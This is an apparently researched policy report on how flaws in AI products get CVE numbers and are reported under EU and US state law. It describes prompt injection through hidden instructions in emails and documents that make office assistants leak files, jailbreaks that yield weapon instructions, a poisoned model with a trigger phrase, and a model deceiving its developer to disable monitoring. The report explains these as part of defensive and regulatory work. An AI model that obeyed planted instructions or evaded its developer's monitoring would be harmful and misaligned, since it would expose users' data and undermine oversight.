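None of the coordinated flaws was among the exploited ones. Ruohonen took this as a sign that the European teams weren't yet checking for exploitation. Coordination could instead have gotten flaws fixed before attackers learned of them, but the data can't show which explanation is right.

### ENISA's roles in the CVE program

ENISA has been a CVE Numbering Authority since January 2024, so it can assign CVE numbers to flaws that EU CSIRTs discover or that others report to them. A CSIRT that can't assign CVE numbers itself can therefore get one without asking an American organization.

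In November 2025 ENISA also became a Root, a body that recruits and trains other numbering authorities, checks that they follow the program's rules, and helps settle disputes. ENISA's *Stepping up our role in Vulnerability Management* describes its Root as a contact point for EU and national authorities, the CSIRTs and partner organizations. Existing European numbering authorities can choose whether to transfer to it.

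On August 6, 2026, ENISA counted 20 numbering authorities under its Root, 12 that it had brought in itself and 8 that had moved from MITRE. The newest were a NATO agency and AISLE, a security company that works with AI. At least two software makers have joined since, XWiki on December 2 and Passbolt, which announced its new status on December 3. If nobody has left, the total is now at least 22. ENISA said in May that more than 90 of the 510 numbering authorities worldwide were eligible to transfer, so most European ones are still under other Roots.

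For a supplier, the main benefit of becoming a numbering authority is speed. XWiki, a French open-source company, used to request each number from an outside body. LorinaB (2026) explains in *XWiki et CryptPad* that waiting for numbers made it harder to release a patch and its security advisory together. XWiki can now assign the number itself when it discloses a flaw. A European AI developer could do the same for flaws in its products.

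In early December 2026, ENISA became a Top-Level Root, the highest level in the CVE program. Only CISA and MITRE had held that status before, according to 蕃新聞's *全球僅三家！歐盟網路安全局獲CVE最高管理權限* (2026), a Taiwanese report based on SC Media's coverage. In April, Infosecurity Magazine's *European Cybersecurity Agency ENISA Seeks Top-Tier Status in CVE Program* (2026) had explained that the promotion would let ENISA help set policy for the whole program and give it a seat on the program's board, which had no European member at the time.

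### What entries for AI products contain

The fields that SC Media lists don't include a label for AI, so a reader has to search for AI flaws by product name or CVE number. They also don't record whether an AI system found the flaw, so the entries for the two PHP flaws don't show that AI helped find them.

Two CVE records from 2025 are examples of what the EUVD can import about AI products. They concern Langflow, the tool for building AI pipelines, and Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. The Copilot record closely resembles the invented example of an assistant that leaks files.

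| Field | Langflow | Microsoft 365 Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| CVE number | CVE-2025-3248 | CVE-2025-32711 |
| Summary | A stranger can run code on the server | A stranger can use "AI command injection" to obtain information |
| Assigned by | VulnCheck, a security company | Microsoft |
| Severity | 9.8 | 9.3 |
| Exploitation | In CISA's catalog since May 2025 | Microsoft knew of no affected customers at publication |
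| Remedy | Update to version 1.3.0 | Microsoft changed the service itself |

The Langflow record works as a CVE record is meant to work. An administrator can look up the installed version, see that it is older than 1.3.0, and update it.

The Copilot record shows that a behavioral flaw can get an ID number. The attack used an email with hidden instructions, which Copilot could read while answering an unrelated question. Like CERT/CC's jailbreak notes, the record gives customers no version to check or update to install, because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers. Customers do learn that data could have leaked before the fix, and they might search old logs for signs of a leak.

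### Why a shared jailbreak normally gets no entry

A jailbreak that works on many companies' models is unlikely to reach the EUVD because the database depends heavily on CVE records. Every entry in Ruohonen's study had a CVE number. CERT/CC's 2025 notes on jailbreaks had none, so the EUVD had no CVE record to import.

Getting a number for a flaw is hard because each numbering authority works within an agreed scope. A supplier acting as a numbering authority usually covers only its own products, and it has little reason to number something it doesn't consider a vulnerability. DeepSeek, for example, denied that a jailbreak reported by CERT/CC was a vulnerability. The flaw in Microsoft's Copilot was harder to dispute because it exposed customers' data.

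It is also unclear how many numbers a shared jailbreak should get. If eight products contain the same faulty library, the library's maintainers can publish one record for all eight suppliers to refer to. Eight separately trained models have no common component like this, even if the same prompt works on all of them. A single number would make the shared attack easy to find, but its record would have to cover eight suppliers who may fix the problem at different times or not at all. Eight numbers would let each supplier describe its own fix, but a reader might not notice that the flaws were related.

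European law doesn't seem to be the obstacle. NIS2 defines a vulnerability as a weakness or flaw in a technology product or service that a cyber threat can exploit, and the EU's definition of a cyber threat mentions harm to information systems, their users "and other persons". This wording leaves more room to include a jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to make a chemical weapon than the US information-sharing act does, because that act focuses on protecting systems. However, the EU definition could be read as also requiring harm to an information system, which such a jailbreak might not cause.

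Someone who finds a jailbreak and wants it listed in the EUVD could ask a European CSIRT to coordinate it and request a CVE number from ENISA. The request would be stronger if the jailbreak also exposed data or let someone misuse a tool. CERT/CC could also assign a CVE number to a jailbreak reported through FLARE-AI, and the EUVD could then import the record. ENISA's senior role in the CVE program may matter more in the long run, because it gives the agency a say in any future rules for numbering such flaws.

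### The funding scare and the case for a European database

In April 2025 MITRE warned that US government funding for the CVE program was about to end. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *EU wants to support bedrock cyber vulnerability program, top official says* that the matter was settled within hours after an outcry from security professionals. But the warning showed that organizations around the world relied on a single American contract. Supporters of a more independent program launched the CVE Foundation on April 16.

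The EUVD opened four weeks later. NIS2 had required it since 2022, so it was not a response to the scare, but the scare did strengthen the case for it. Sylvain Cortes of the security company Hackuity told Computer Weekly that the database was a good initiative given the funding trouble. The Dutch disclosure group DIVD later moved from MITRE's Root to ENISA's for similar reasons. DIVD's *We have moved to ENISA as its Root CNA* says that the group had a good relationship with MITRE, but that US budget cuts had shown the danger of relying on one organization in one country.

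The database alone reduces this dependence only a little. If the CVE program had shut down in 2025, Europe would have kept a public website, its own numbering scheme and copies of old records, but it would have lost most of its supply of new records. CyberMaterial puts the number of new vulnerabilities at more than 40,000 a year, whereas the European authorities in Ruohonen's study had coordinated 1,291 in a little over a year. The EUVD also relies on CISA for much of its information about exploitation.

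ENISA's work as a Root probably does more for Europe's independence, because each new numbering authority adds people who know how to check a flaw and write a record. Those people could continue their work under another system if the American one failed. But in April 2026 Infosecurity Magazine still described CISA as the CVE program's sole sponsor, so ENISA's promotion gave the agency more influence over the program but did not remove the financial risk.

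### Would two databases split the record?

A second database could undo the main benefit of CVE numbers, which is that everyone can use the same number for the same flaw. A hospital might receive a warning that gives only an EUVD number while its scanning software recognizes only CVE numbers. Someone would have to match the two numbers and might miss a match. The problem would be worse if some flaws were listed in only one database.

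ENISA says it aims at "reinforcing, rather than fragmenting" the shared system of identifiers. It adds its own number to the CVE number instead of replacing it, and it coordinates its work as a Root with CISA and MITRE. The evidence so far supports ENISA's claim. Ruohonen found a CVE number on all of the roughly 2,800 entries studied, though the study covered only exploited and European-coordinated flaws.

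Records that share a number can still differ in quality. Julian Brownlow Davies, a vice president at the bug bounty company Bugcrowd, told Security Boulevard in *EU Stakes Out Digital Sovereignty With Vulnerability Database* (2025) that the EUVD needed close integration and real-time updates to be more than "just a parallel record". If a supplier discovered that its first patch for an AI model server didn't work, and the CVE record changed before the EUVD entry did, a company that checked only the EUVD would wrongly believe it was safe. Ruohonen called for research on the EUVD's accuracy and timeliness because earlier studies had found errors in the US National Vulnerability Database.

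## Mandatory reports under the Cyber Resilience Act

Organizations can choose whether to list a flaw in the EUVD, but manufacturers have less choice once attackers start using it. Since September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required a manufacturer that learns of such an attack on its product to warn the authorities within 24 hours. Manufacturers file these warnings on the Single Reporting Platform, a non-public website that ENISA runs. (A "manufacturer" under the Act is whoever supplies a product commercially under its own name, so the term includes software companies.)

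Most of the Act's other rules, such as those on secure design, don't apply until December 11, 2027. The reporting rules don't treat AI separately, so whether a company must report an attack on an AI system depends on whether the system is a product under the Act and whether the attacker exploited a vulnerability in the legal sense.

### What manufacturers must report

ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (last updated October 15), a guide to the platform, gives the legal definitions. An *actively exploited vulnerability* is one for which there is "reliable evidence" that a malicious actor has used it against a system without the owner's permission. An *incident having an impact on the security of the product* is one that harms, or could harm, the product's ability to protect the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or functions.

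Manufacturers have to report an incident only if it is severe. Under Article 14(5) of the Act, an incident is severe if it harms, or could harm, the product's ability to protect sensitive or important data or functions, or if it has led, or could lead, to malicious code running in the product or in a user's systems.

If a thief steals files through the office assistant from the earlier examples by hiding text in a document, the thief has exploited a vulnerability in the assistant. A break-in at the supplier's update server that could let the thief send malicious code to every customer is a severe incident, even if the assistant has no flaw.

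A manufacturer's duty to report a vulnerability depends on evidence that an attacker has used it. Under the European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025), a manufacturer doesn't have to report a flaw found by a good-faith researcher or a testing laboratory if there is no evidence that an attacker used it first. Microsoft knew of no affected customers when it disclosed the 2025 Copilot flaw, so that flaw would not have required a report even if the Act had already applied. According to *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), a blog post by the security firm Schutzwerk, Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, gave the example in a September webinar of a published attack that doesn't require a report because nobody has seen an attacker use it.

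The reporting duty also covers products that were already on the market in September, including those the manufacturer no longer supports. The maker of a discontinued AI device may not have to fix it but still has to report an attack on it. According to *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary of the Commission's guidance, a manufacturer doesn't have to report exploitation it knew about before September 11. If it knew only of the flaw by then, it must report if it later learns of an attack.

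### Which AI systems are products?

The Act applies to a "product with digital elements", meaning a software or hardware product together with its "remote data processing solutions". The product must be able to connect, directly or indirectly, to a device or network, and it must be supplied commercially, even if free of charge. The Commission approved guidance on this definition in July 2026. The guidance isn't binding, but national authorities will probably follow it, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

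For software, the main test is where it runs. A coding assistant that a company sells to run on the customer's own computer is a product, and so is an AI browser extension or phone app. Software that runs on the supplier's servers doesn't become a product just because people can use it over the internet, according to the guidance quoted by the law firm Lewis Silkin.

A device that contains a model, such as a smart speaker or a robot vacuum, is also a product, and the model is part of it. An earlier draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) counted any software that a device needs for its functions as part of the product, even if the user downloads it separately. A manufacturer therefore can't take a model out of the Act's scope by having users download it later.

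A hosted model is part of a product if it processes data remotely, the product would lose a function without it, and the manufacturer developed it or had it custom-built. One of the Commission's examples is an industrial robot that sends camera data to a remote service, which calculates where a part is and sends back commands to pick it up. Because the manufacturer wrote the service, the robot includes it, even though it runs on rented servers. The example doesn't mention AI, but a vision model could do the same job.

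Many AI products instead rely on a model licensed from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The closest example in the draft is a banking app with a customer-support chat that an outside company built and runs. The chat isn't part of the app under the Act, because the bank didn't develop it, but the bank has to treat it like a third-party component and guard against its risks. Light customization of a licensed service doesn't change this.

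A manufacturer must report a flaw in a third-party component only if attackers have exploited it in the manufacturer's own product. The component's maker must also report it if it sells the component as a product, but a model that customers can reach only over the internet may not count as a product. If attackers exploit the same weakness in ten apps built on one hosted model, the law might require reports from all ten app makers but not from the model's developer.

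A stand-alone chatbot that people use in a browser isn't a product under the Act. But if the same company offers a phone app for the chatbot, the app is a product. Because the app can't answer anything without the company's hosted model, the model then seems to meet all three conditions. The same attack on the model could therefore require a report if it reached a victim through the app but not through the browser. The browser version may still fall under other laws. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the official text of the Act, medium-sized and larger cloud providers are subject to NIS2. The EU's AI Act also has its own incident reports.

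Open-weight models are the hardest to classify. Under the Act, software consists of "computer code", which, according to the draft guidance, means instructions in a programming language or in binary form for a processor. A file of model weights contains numbers rather than instructions, so it may not be software. A download that also includes the program needed to run the model does contain software.

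If the weights do count as software, the open-source rules may exempt their developer. To qualify, the developer must share the source code openly and allow anyone to use, change and redistribute it. Many open-weight models could fail this test because their developers forbid certain uses or don't publish the training code. It also isn't settled what counts as a model's "source code". Oddly, a company that gives away a model might have to report attacks on it if the license is restrictive, but not if the license is fully open.

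An open license doesn't exempt a developer from reporting if they make money from the model, for instance by charging for it or selling support at a profit. An AI company that gives away a model partly to attract customers to its paid services is a borderline case. Foundations and other organizations that provide long-term support to open-source projects are called stewards in the Act, and will have a limited duty to report from December 11, 2027.

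A company that builds an open-weight model into a paid product is the manufacturer of the whole product. Suppose it unknowingly used the poisoned model from the earlier examples, and an attacker then exploited the trigger phrase to get insecure code into a customer's software. The company would have to report this, even if neither the hub nor the person who uploaded the model had to.

### Can a jailbreak or prompt injection be an exploited vulnerability?

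The Commission doesn't seem to have discussed either kind of attack in its guidance on the Act. In the draft, it said only that it might later explain how the Act relates to the AI Act. Its FAQ does describe exploitation as a security breach that affects users or other people and results from a malicious actor's use of a flaw in the product.

The attack on the office assistant fits this description. The thief acted maliciously and without the owner's permission, and the theft of the files was a breach. The definition doesn't require a coding error, so a weakness in the model's behavior can count.

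A jailbreak is less likely to qualify. If someone gets a chatbot app to explain how to make a weapon, nobody's data or device has been breached. One could argue that the user exploited the supplier's servers without permission, since the supplier's terms forbid jailbreaks, but there would still be no breach. If a jailbreak does cause a breach and the AI system is part of a product, the manufacturer would probably have to report it. For example, a stranger might persuade a shop's support bot to show another customer's orders, or a burglar might get a home assistant to unlock the door by shouting a command through a window.

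Prompt injection can be hard to prove. A burglar who breaks into a computer often leaves strange files or log entries, whereas a manipulated assistant uses its normal permissions for what looks like normal work. The Commission's FAQ doesn't require manufacturers to monitor for attacks in order to meet the reporting duty. A supplier that keeps no record of what its assistant reads and sends will therefore learn of fewer attacks, and owe fewer reports, than a supplier that keeps careful logs. (Its customers may prefer it that way, since such logs would contain their documents.)

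It is also unclear when a new attack exploits a new vulnerability. ENISA requires only one notification for each exploited vulnerability. If attackers reword the planted text to get around a fix, the supplier could call this the weakness it already reported or a new one. Similarly, a supplier that knew of prompt injection attacks on its assistant last spring, before the September cutoff, might argue that it never has to report later ones. Authorities would have good reason to reject this argument, because it would exempt a whole class of attacks, but the guidance doesn't clearly rule it out.

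### A timeline for the leaking office assistant

Suppose the supplier of the office assistant is based in Dublin and sells it as a desktop program, so the Act applies. The deadlines run from when the supplier becomes aware of the exploitation. Under the draft guidance, that is when an initial assessment gives the supplier "a reasonable degree of certainty". The supplier has to investigate a customer's complaint immediately, but the complaint doesn't start the deadlines running.

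| Date in 2026 | Event | The supplier's duty |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, October 5, 9:00 | A customer reports that files went to an unknown address | Assess the complaint immediately |
| Tuesday, October 6, 15:00 | Engineers find hidden text in a document and match it to the transfer in the customer's logs | The supplier is now aware |
| Wednesday, October 7, 15:00 | 24 hours have passed | Early warning due |
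| Friday, October 9, 15:00 | 72 hours have passed | Full notification due |
| Friday, October 16 | An update stops the assistant from sending files to outside addresses | The 14 days begin |
| Friday, October 30 | 14 days have passed | Final report due |

These are the latest permitted times, since the manufacturer must report "without undue delay". *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a guide from Ireland's national cybersecurity center (NCSC), describes the early warning as a basic notice and tells manufacturers not to delay it for a deep technical analysis. The notification adds a first estimate of severity, the cause and any temporary workaround. The final report contains the complete analysis and details of the fix.

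For a severe incident, such as the break-in at the update server, the final report is due one month after the notification instead. If the supplier sent the notification on October 9, it would have until November 9.

The final report on an exploited vulnerability is due within 14 days of a fix or "mitigating measure" becoming available, so a supplier that produces neither never reaches the deadline. Blocking outside addresses should be enough to start the 14 days, even if the model still follows instructions in planted text. It is less clear whether retraining would count if it cut the attack's success rate from 28% to 2%, since the attack would still sometimes work.

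The deadline shown on the platform could mislead the supplier. ENISA explained in October that the platform set the notification deadline at 48 hours after the early warning, whereas the legal deadline is 72 hours after awareness. If the supplier had sent its warning promptly, at 18:00 on Tuesday, the platform would have shown the notification as overdue from 18:00 on Thursday, 21 hours before the legal deadline.

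The supplier should also keep its own record of when it became aware. At launch, the platform had no field for that time in reports of exploited vulnerabilities, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). If an authority later asks why the supplier didn't start counting the reporting deadline sooner, the engineers' notes may be the only evidence.

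The supplier must also tell affected users, and sometimes all users, about the problem and what they can do. Here, customers could turn off file sending until the update arrives and search their logs for earlier leaks. The draft guidance lets a manufacturer limit technical details to the customers concerned. If the manufacturer doesn't inform users in time, the national CSIRT may do so.

### Who sees a report

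The manufacturer selects the CSIRT that receives its report by following rules in the Act. It is usually the CSIRT in the country where the manufacturer makes most decisions about its products' cybersecurity, so the Dublin supplier reports to Ireland's CSIRT. A manufacturer with no establishment in the EU goes first by the location of the authorized representative that covers the most products, then by its importers and distributors, and finally by which country has the most users. A report to the wrong CSIRT may be invalid, in which case the manufacturer has to submit it again.

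ENISA normally gets the report at the same time as the CSIRT. The CSIRT then passes it to its counterparts in other countries where the product is available, which could mean every EU country for software sold online. It also shares some of the information with the market surveillance authorities, the national regulators who enforce the Act. The public doesn't see the reports, although fixed flaws can later enter the EUVD.

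Article 16 allows the CSIRT that first receives a report to delay passing it to the others for justified cybersecurity reasons, such as a coordinated disclosure that is under way. The delay can last no longer than strictly necessary. Manufacturers can request a delay, but the CSIRT decides. According to its *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting, the European Commission adopted a delegated regulation on December 11, 2025, that sets out in more detail when a CSIRT may use these grounds.

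ENISA still receives the full report during an ordinary delay. It gets only an outline in what the Act calls "particularly exceptional circumstances". The manufacturer has to claim in its 72-hour notification that at least one of these conditions applies:

- as far as anyone knows, attackers have exploited the flaw only in the first CSIRT's country;
- passing on the information immediately would probably harm that country's essential interests;
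- passing it on would itself create an imminent and high cybersecurity risk.

ENISA then learns that a report exists, which product it concerns and roughly how the attack works. If ENISA sees a risk to the EU market as a whole, it can recommend that the CSIRT release the rest of the report.

The Dublin supplier might claim the last condition, because anyone who read the planted text could reuse it until the update came out on October 16. But if the Irish CSIRT held the report back, its Spanish counterpart couldn't warn a hospital in Madrid to turn off file sending. The supplier could avoid this conflict by describing what the attack does and leaving out the text. Suppliers describe the "general nature of the exploit" on the platform's form, so a working copy shouldn't be necessary.

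### The objection to pooling unpatched flaws

For many flaws, the strictest reporting deadlines fall before a fix exists. In October 2023, while the Act was still a draft, dozens of security specialists warned in an open letter that dozens of government agencies would gain access to a real-time database of unpatched flaws. They feared that hackers would try to steal the data and that governments would use it for surveillance. They wanted manufacturers to report after a fix was available and the law to forbid agencies from using the reports for intelligence or attacks.

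The duty covers only flaws that attackers already use, so a thief who broke into the platform would find fewer secrets than in a collection of newly discovered flaws, such as the one critics of Gold Eagle worry about. The early warning is also brief, so a manufacturer can often send it before writing down how the attack works. The delays under Article 16 further limit how many agencies hold the details. ENISA requires users to log in with a second factor, tested the platform's security before launch, and must tell the Commission and the national CSIRTs about any security incident that affects the platform.

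These safeguards deal better with theft than with misuse by governments. ENISA may receive only an outline, which limits how far the details spread, but the first CSIRT still receives the full report, and a government that wanted to use the flaw would need only one copy. A flaw that some attackers already know can also still be useful to others. If a criminal group has used it against three companies, a foreign intelligence service that learns of it could still use it against thousands.

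The risk is greater for attacks on a model's behavior. An attacker who reads a description of an ordinary coding error may still need days to build a working attack, although AI is shortening that time. A prompt injection attack consists of planted text, which anyone can copy into a new document. Even a summary, such as "the assistant follows instructions in a document's footnotes", could be enough for an experienced attacker. Still, waiting for a complete fix could mean never reporting such attacks, since suppliers can often reduce the weakness but not remove it. A short early report with few technical details is probably the best compromise.

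### Reports from researchers

Under Article 15, anyone may voluntarily report a vulnerability, an incident, a near miss, or a cyber threat that could affect a product's level of risk. This would be the natural route for reporting a vulnerability that no attacker has exploited yet. It might also suit a jailbreak, since a person can report a threat without showing that anyone has breached the product.

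The platform doesn't accept voluntary reports yet, even from manufacturers. ENISA plans to add them but has given no date. Until then, a researcher has to contact a national CSIRT directly, and a CSIRT may mark a report submitted through the platform as invalid if it comes from anyone other than a manufacturer.

Under Article 15, a voluntary report doesn't create new obligations for the researcher or anyone else who makes it, although this doesn't prevent a criminal investigation. CSIRTs may deal with mandatory reports before voluntary ones. If someone other than the manufacturer reports active exploitation, the CSIRT has to inform the manufacturer without undue delay.

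A researcher's report to the supplier can also affect whether the 24-hour deadline applies. A report that shows only that an attack is possible creates no duty to tell the authorities. If it also includes evidence of real attacks, such as a malicious document found in a victim's inbox, the supplier has to assess that evidence immediately and notify the authorities if it finds the evidence reliable. Researchers who have such evidence should put it at the top of the report.

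### Penalties

Under Article 64, a manufacturer that fails to report can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Companies with fewer than 50 employees may be exempt from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline, but not for missing the later ones. Open-source stewards don't face fines.

Article 64, which sets the fines, takes effect with most of the Act on December 11, 2027, so a manufacturer that misses a reporting deadline before then may face no fine under it. For the first 15 months of mandatory reporting, compliance may depend more on reputation, customers' contracts, and companies' wish to practice before penalties begin.

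### The platform since September

The platform opened on September 11, the day the duty began. ENISA had tested it with national CSIRTs and some manufacturers, but it opened without several planned features, including voluntary reporting and a way for companies to submit reports automatically from their own systems. Without automatic submission, an employee has to fill in the form by hand, which is manageable for a company with one exploited flaw but could burden a large supplier during a wave of attacks. In October the platform was still available only in English.

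An employee can create an account on the platform and report immediately. ENISA allows up to 20 reports before the CSIRT has confirmed that the employee represents the manufacturer. If the platform goes down, manufacturers can warn their CSIRT directly but must still file the official report once it is back online. Ireland accepts these warnings by email only if ENISA has declared the platform offline.

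Companies appear to be using the reporting platform. In October, ENISA added FAQ answers for people who had filed a report by mistake and for manufacturers who wondered why ENISA had contacted them about a report. According to its *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* page, ENISA upgraded the platform to version 1.3 on November 4 and began revising the instructions to match.

As of early December, ENISA doesn't seem to have published the number of reports or how many concerned AI products. It has to prepare a report on trends every two years. The first is due by September 2028, but it may not be public.

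## Reports that AI laws require from model developers

The Cyber Resilience Act probably doesn't cover a jailbreak that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon, because nobody has broken into a product. AI laws can cover such cases because their reporting duties depend mainly on the resulting harm, not on the kind of flaw. The EU's AI Act has two such duties, one for developers of the most powerful models and one for suppliers of AI systems with sensitive uses. California and New York have each passed a law for developers of "frontier" models, those trained with the most computing power.

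This was the position in early December 2026:

| | EU AI Act, Article 55 | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Suppliers of high-risk AI systems | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
| Trigger | A serious incident | A serious incident probably linked to the system | A critical safety incident | A critical safety incident |
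| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | 2, 10 or 15 days | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
| Recipient | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | A national regulator, or the AI Office for some systems | The Office of Emergency Services; in imminent danger, an authority such as the police | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
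| Confidentiality | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information | Same as Article 55 | Closed to public-records requests | Probably similar to California's |
| In force? | Since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 | On paper since August 2026, but probably without effect until December 2027 | Since January 2026 | From January 1, 2027 |

### The most powerful models in the EU

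Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must "keep track of, document, and report" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures, according to the legal text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*. The article sets no number of days. The deadlines come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute has put its safety chapter online. The time allowed depends on what the model contributed to:

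- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

The time limit for reporting starts when the company knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the company's response. The root cause analysis can come later.

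If a developer learns on March 1, 2027, that its model probably contributed to a death, its first report is due by March 11, and it must send updates at least every four weeks after that. If it resolves the incident on June 1, the final report is due by July 31. Resolving the incident requires repairing the harm where possible and reducing the related risks. A developer that can't fix its model's behavior therefore has to keep sending updates, whereas under the Cyber Resilience Act it might never have to file a final report.

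The five-day deadline covers cybersecurity breaches, which the AI Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention. A company that follows the Code should report the theft of its weights even if the thief hasn't used them yet. Meta, which declined to sign the Code in 2025, has the same duty under Article 55 for any model in this category, but without the fixed deadlines.

### High-risk systems and the Digital Omnibus

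Typical high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act include software that ranks job applicants and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. If such a system causes a serious incident, the supplier must tell the national product regulator (the market surveillance authority) in the country where it occurred, according to Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*. The supplier usually has 15 days to report, but only 10 for a death and two for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread violation of EU laws that protect individuals' interests. The first report may be incomplete. Makers of AI medical devices report only violations of fundamental rights this way, because medical device law has its own rules for reporting injuries.

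Probably no one has to file such a report yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amended the AI Act in July 2026, didn't change Article 73, which has applied since August 2. But it postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules start on December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. Until then, Article 73 seems to have no systems to apply to. In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the amendments, EU lawmakers blame the delay on late technical standards and on countries that were slow to set up their authorities.

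The duty won't apply to some systems even after those dates. If a supplier first sells a hiring tool in November 2027, the Act's high-risk rules won't cover it until its design changes significantly, and the supplier can keep selling new copies in the meantime. Retraining the model inside the tool might count as a significant change, but the Act's text is unclear on this. Suppliers of systems for public authorities have to comply by August 2, 2030, even if the design hasn't changed.

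The Omnibus also changed who receives some reports. Under Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the amended provisions, a company usually reports to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, if it builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model. The same applies to systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. For example, OpenAI would report to the AI Office about a hiring tool built on its own model, while a startup selling a similar tool built on OpenAI's model would report to a national regulator.

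The country that most needs the information could be left out, because the AI Office only has to forward a report to the regulator where the supplier or its legal representative is located. If an incident happened in Spain and the supplier's representative was in Ireland, the AI Office would have to send the report to the Irish regulator. Under the ordinary rule, the Spanish regulator would have received it directly.

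In November 2025, the Commission proposed a single website, run by ENISA, for incident reports under several cybersecurity and data protection laws. The proposal is in a separate bill from the Omnibus on AI, which doesn't create a single entry point for reports. For now, the supplier of a high-risk AI product might have to report the same attack to ENISA's existing platform under the Cyber Resilience Act and again under Article 73. The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 was meant to explain such overlaps, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The Commission published the draft for comment in September 2025, after the legal deadline for the finished guidance, and doesn't seem to have issued a final version.

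### California and New York

California's law covers four kinds of critical safety incident. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier developer must report:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, if it results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
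- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of a few specified dangers, such as a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction or evading human control.

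Only the fourth kind of incident requires no harm. It would include a model secretly disabling its developer's monitoring during ordinary work, if this made a catastrophe materially more likely. The developer wouldn't have to report the same behavior in a test designed to provoke it, although a test is where the developer would be most likely to notice it.

The statute requires developers to send the urgent 24-hour warning to an authority suited to the danger, such as a police force or public safety agency. They must still report to the Office of Emergency Services (OES) within 15 days. Law firm summaries such as Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* describe the two requirements together, which makes the 24-hour rule easy to misread.

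New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, after amendments that brought it closer to California's law, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The two states use the same definition of catastrophic risk, so New York's reporting duty will probably leave out many of the same flaws as California's.

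The main difference is speed. Developers in New York have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, but the period starts when the developer determines that one has occurred, according to the governor's signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A company that investigates slowly could report later than its competitors without missing the deadline. Under the memo, a developer may also explain the limits of its knowledge if an unaffiliated party has modified its model, as will often happen with open-weight models.

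### Two findings that may go unreported

Suppose a researcher shows several developers a jailbreak that gets their models to give usable instructions for a chemical weapon, but nobody has misused it. Neither state requires a report, because there has been no harm and no model has deceived its developer. Article 73 doesn't apply to an ordinary chatbot, and Article 55 requires a report only after a serious incident.

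The AI Office may also learn of a vulnerability through updates to a developer's Model Report. A developer that follows the Code of Practice gives the AI Office this report before releasing a model, explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. If something materially undermines that explanation, the developer must update the report and give the AI Office access within five business days of confirming the update. A jailbreak that defeats the main safeguard against chemical weapons could well require an update, but the developer decides whether it does, and the Code allows a "reasonable amount of time" to complete the update.

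Near misses are another reason to update a Model Report. The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. If the police arrested someone who had used the jailbreak to plan an attack, that would clearly be a near miss. A researcher's test of the jailbreak is a weaker case, since nobody intended to use the model's answer.

If an attacker used the jailbreak and killed three people, the Code would require a report within ten days. California law might not, because three deaths are far below its threshold of 50. A lawyer could argue that California requires a report because the deaths resulted from a risk that threatened many more people, but a developer that preferred not to report could plausibly read the law as not requiring one.

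A leak from the office assistant is easier to report under cybersecurity law than under AI law. If a thief uses hidden text to steal one customer's invoices, the Cyber Resilience Act can require a warning within 24 hours. Neither state law applies, because nobody is hurt and the damage is far below $1 billion. The rules for high-risk systems don't apply either, because an ordinary office assistant isn't one. Under the Code, the theft might count as a serious cybersecurity breach, particularly if it affected hundreds of customers, but the duty to report falls on the developer of the underlying model, which may be a different company and may never hear of the theft. If a researcher finds the same flaw before any thief does, none of these laws requires an incident report.

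If a flaw could help someone kill thousands of people, a report after the fact comes too late to be of much use. There are still reasonable arguments for requiring reports only after harm occurs. People find jailbreaks constantly, and an agency that received reports of all of them would soon have the same backlog as the software maintainers whom Gold Eagle is supposed to help. Death and injury are also easier to recognize than the potential for harm. A duty limited to jailbreaks that defeat safeguards against mass-casualty weapons would produce far fewer reports, and developers already treat these jailbreaks as a separate category in their bounty programs.

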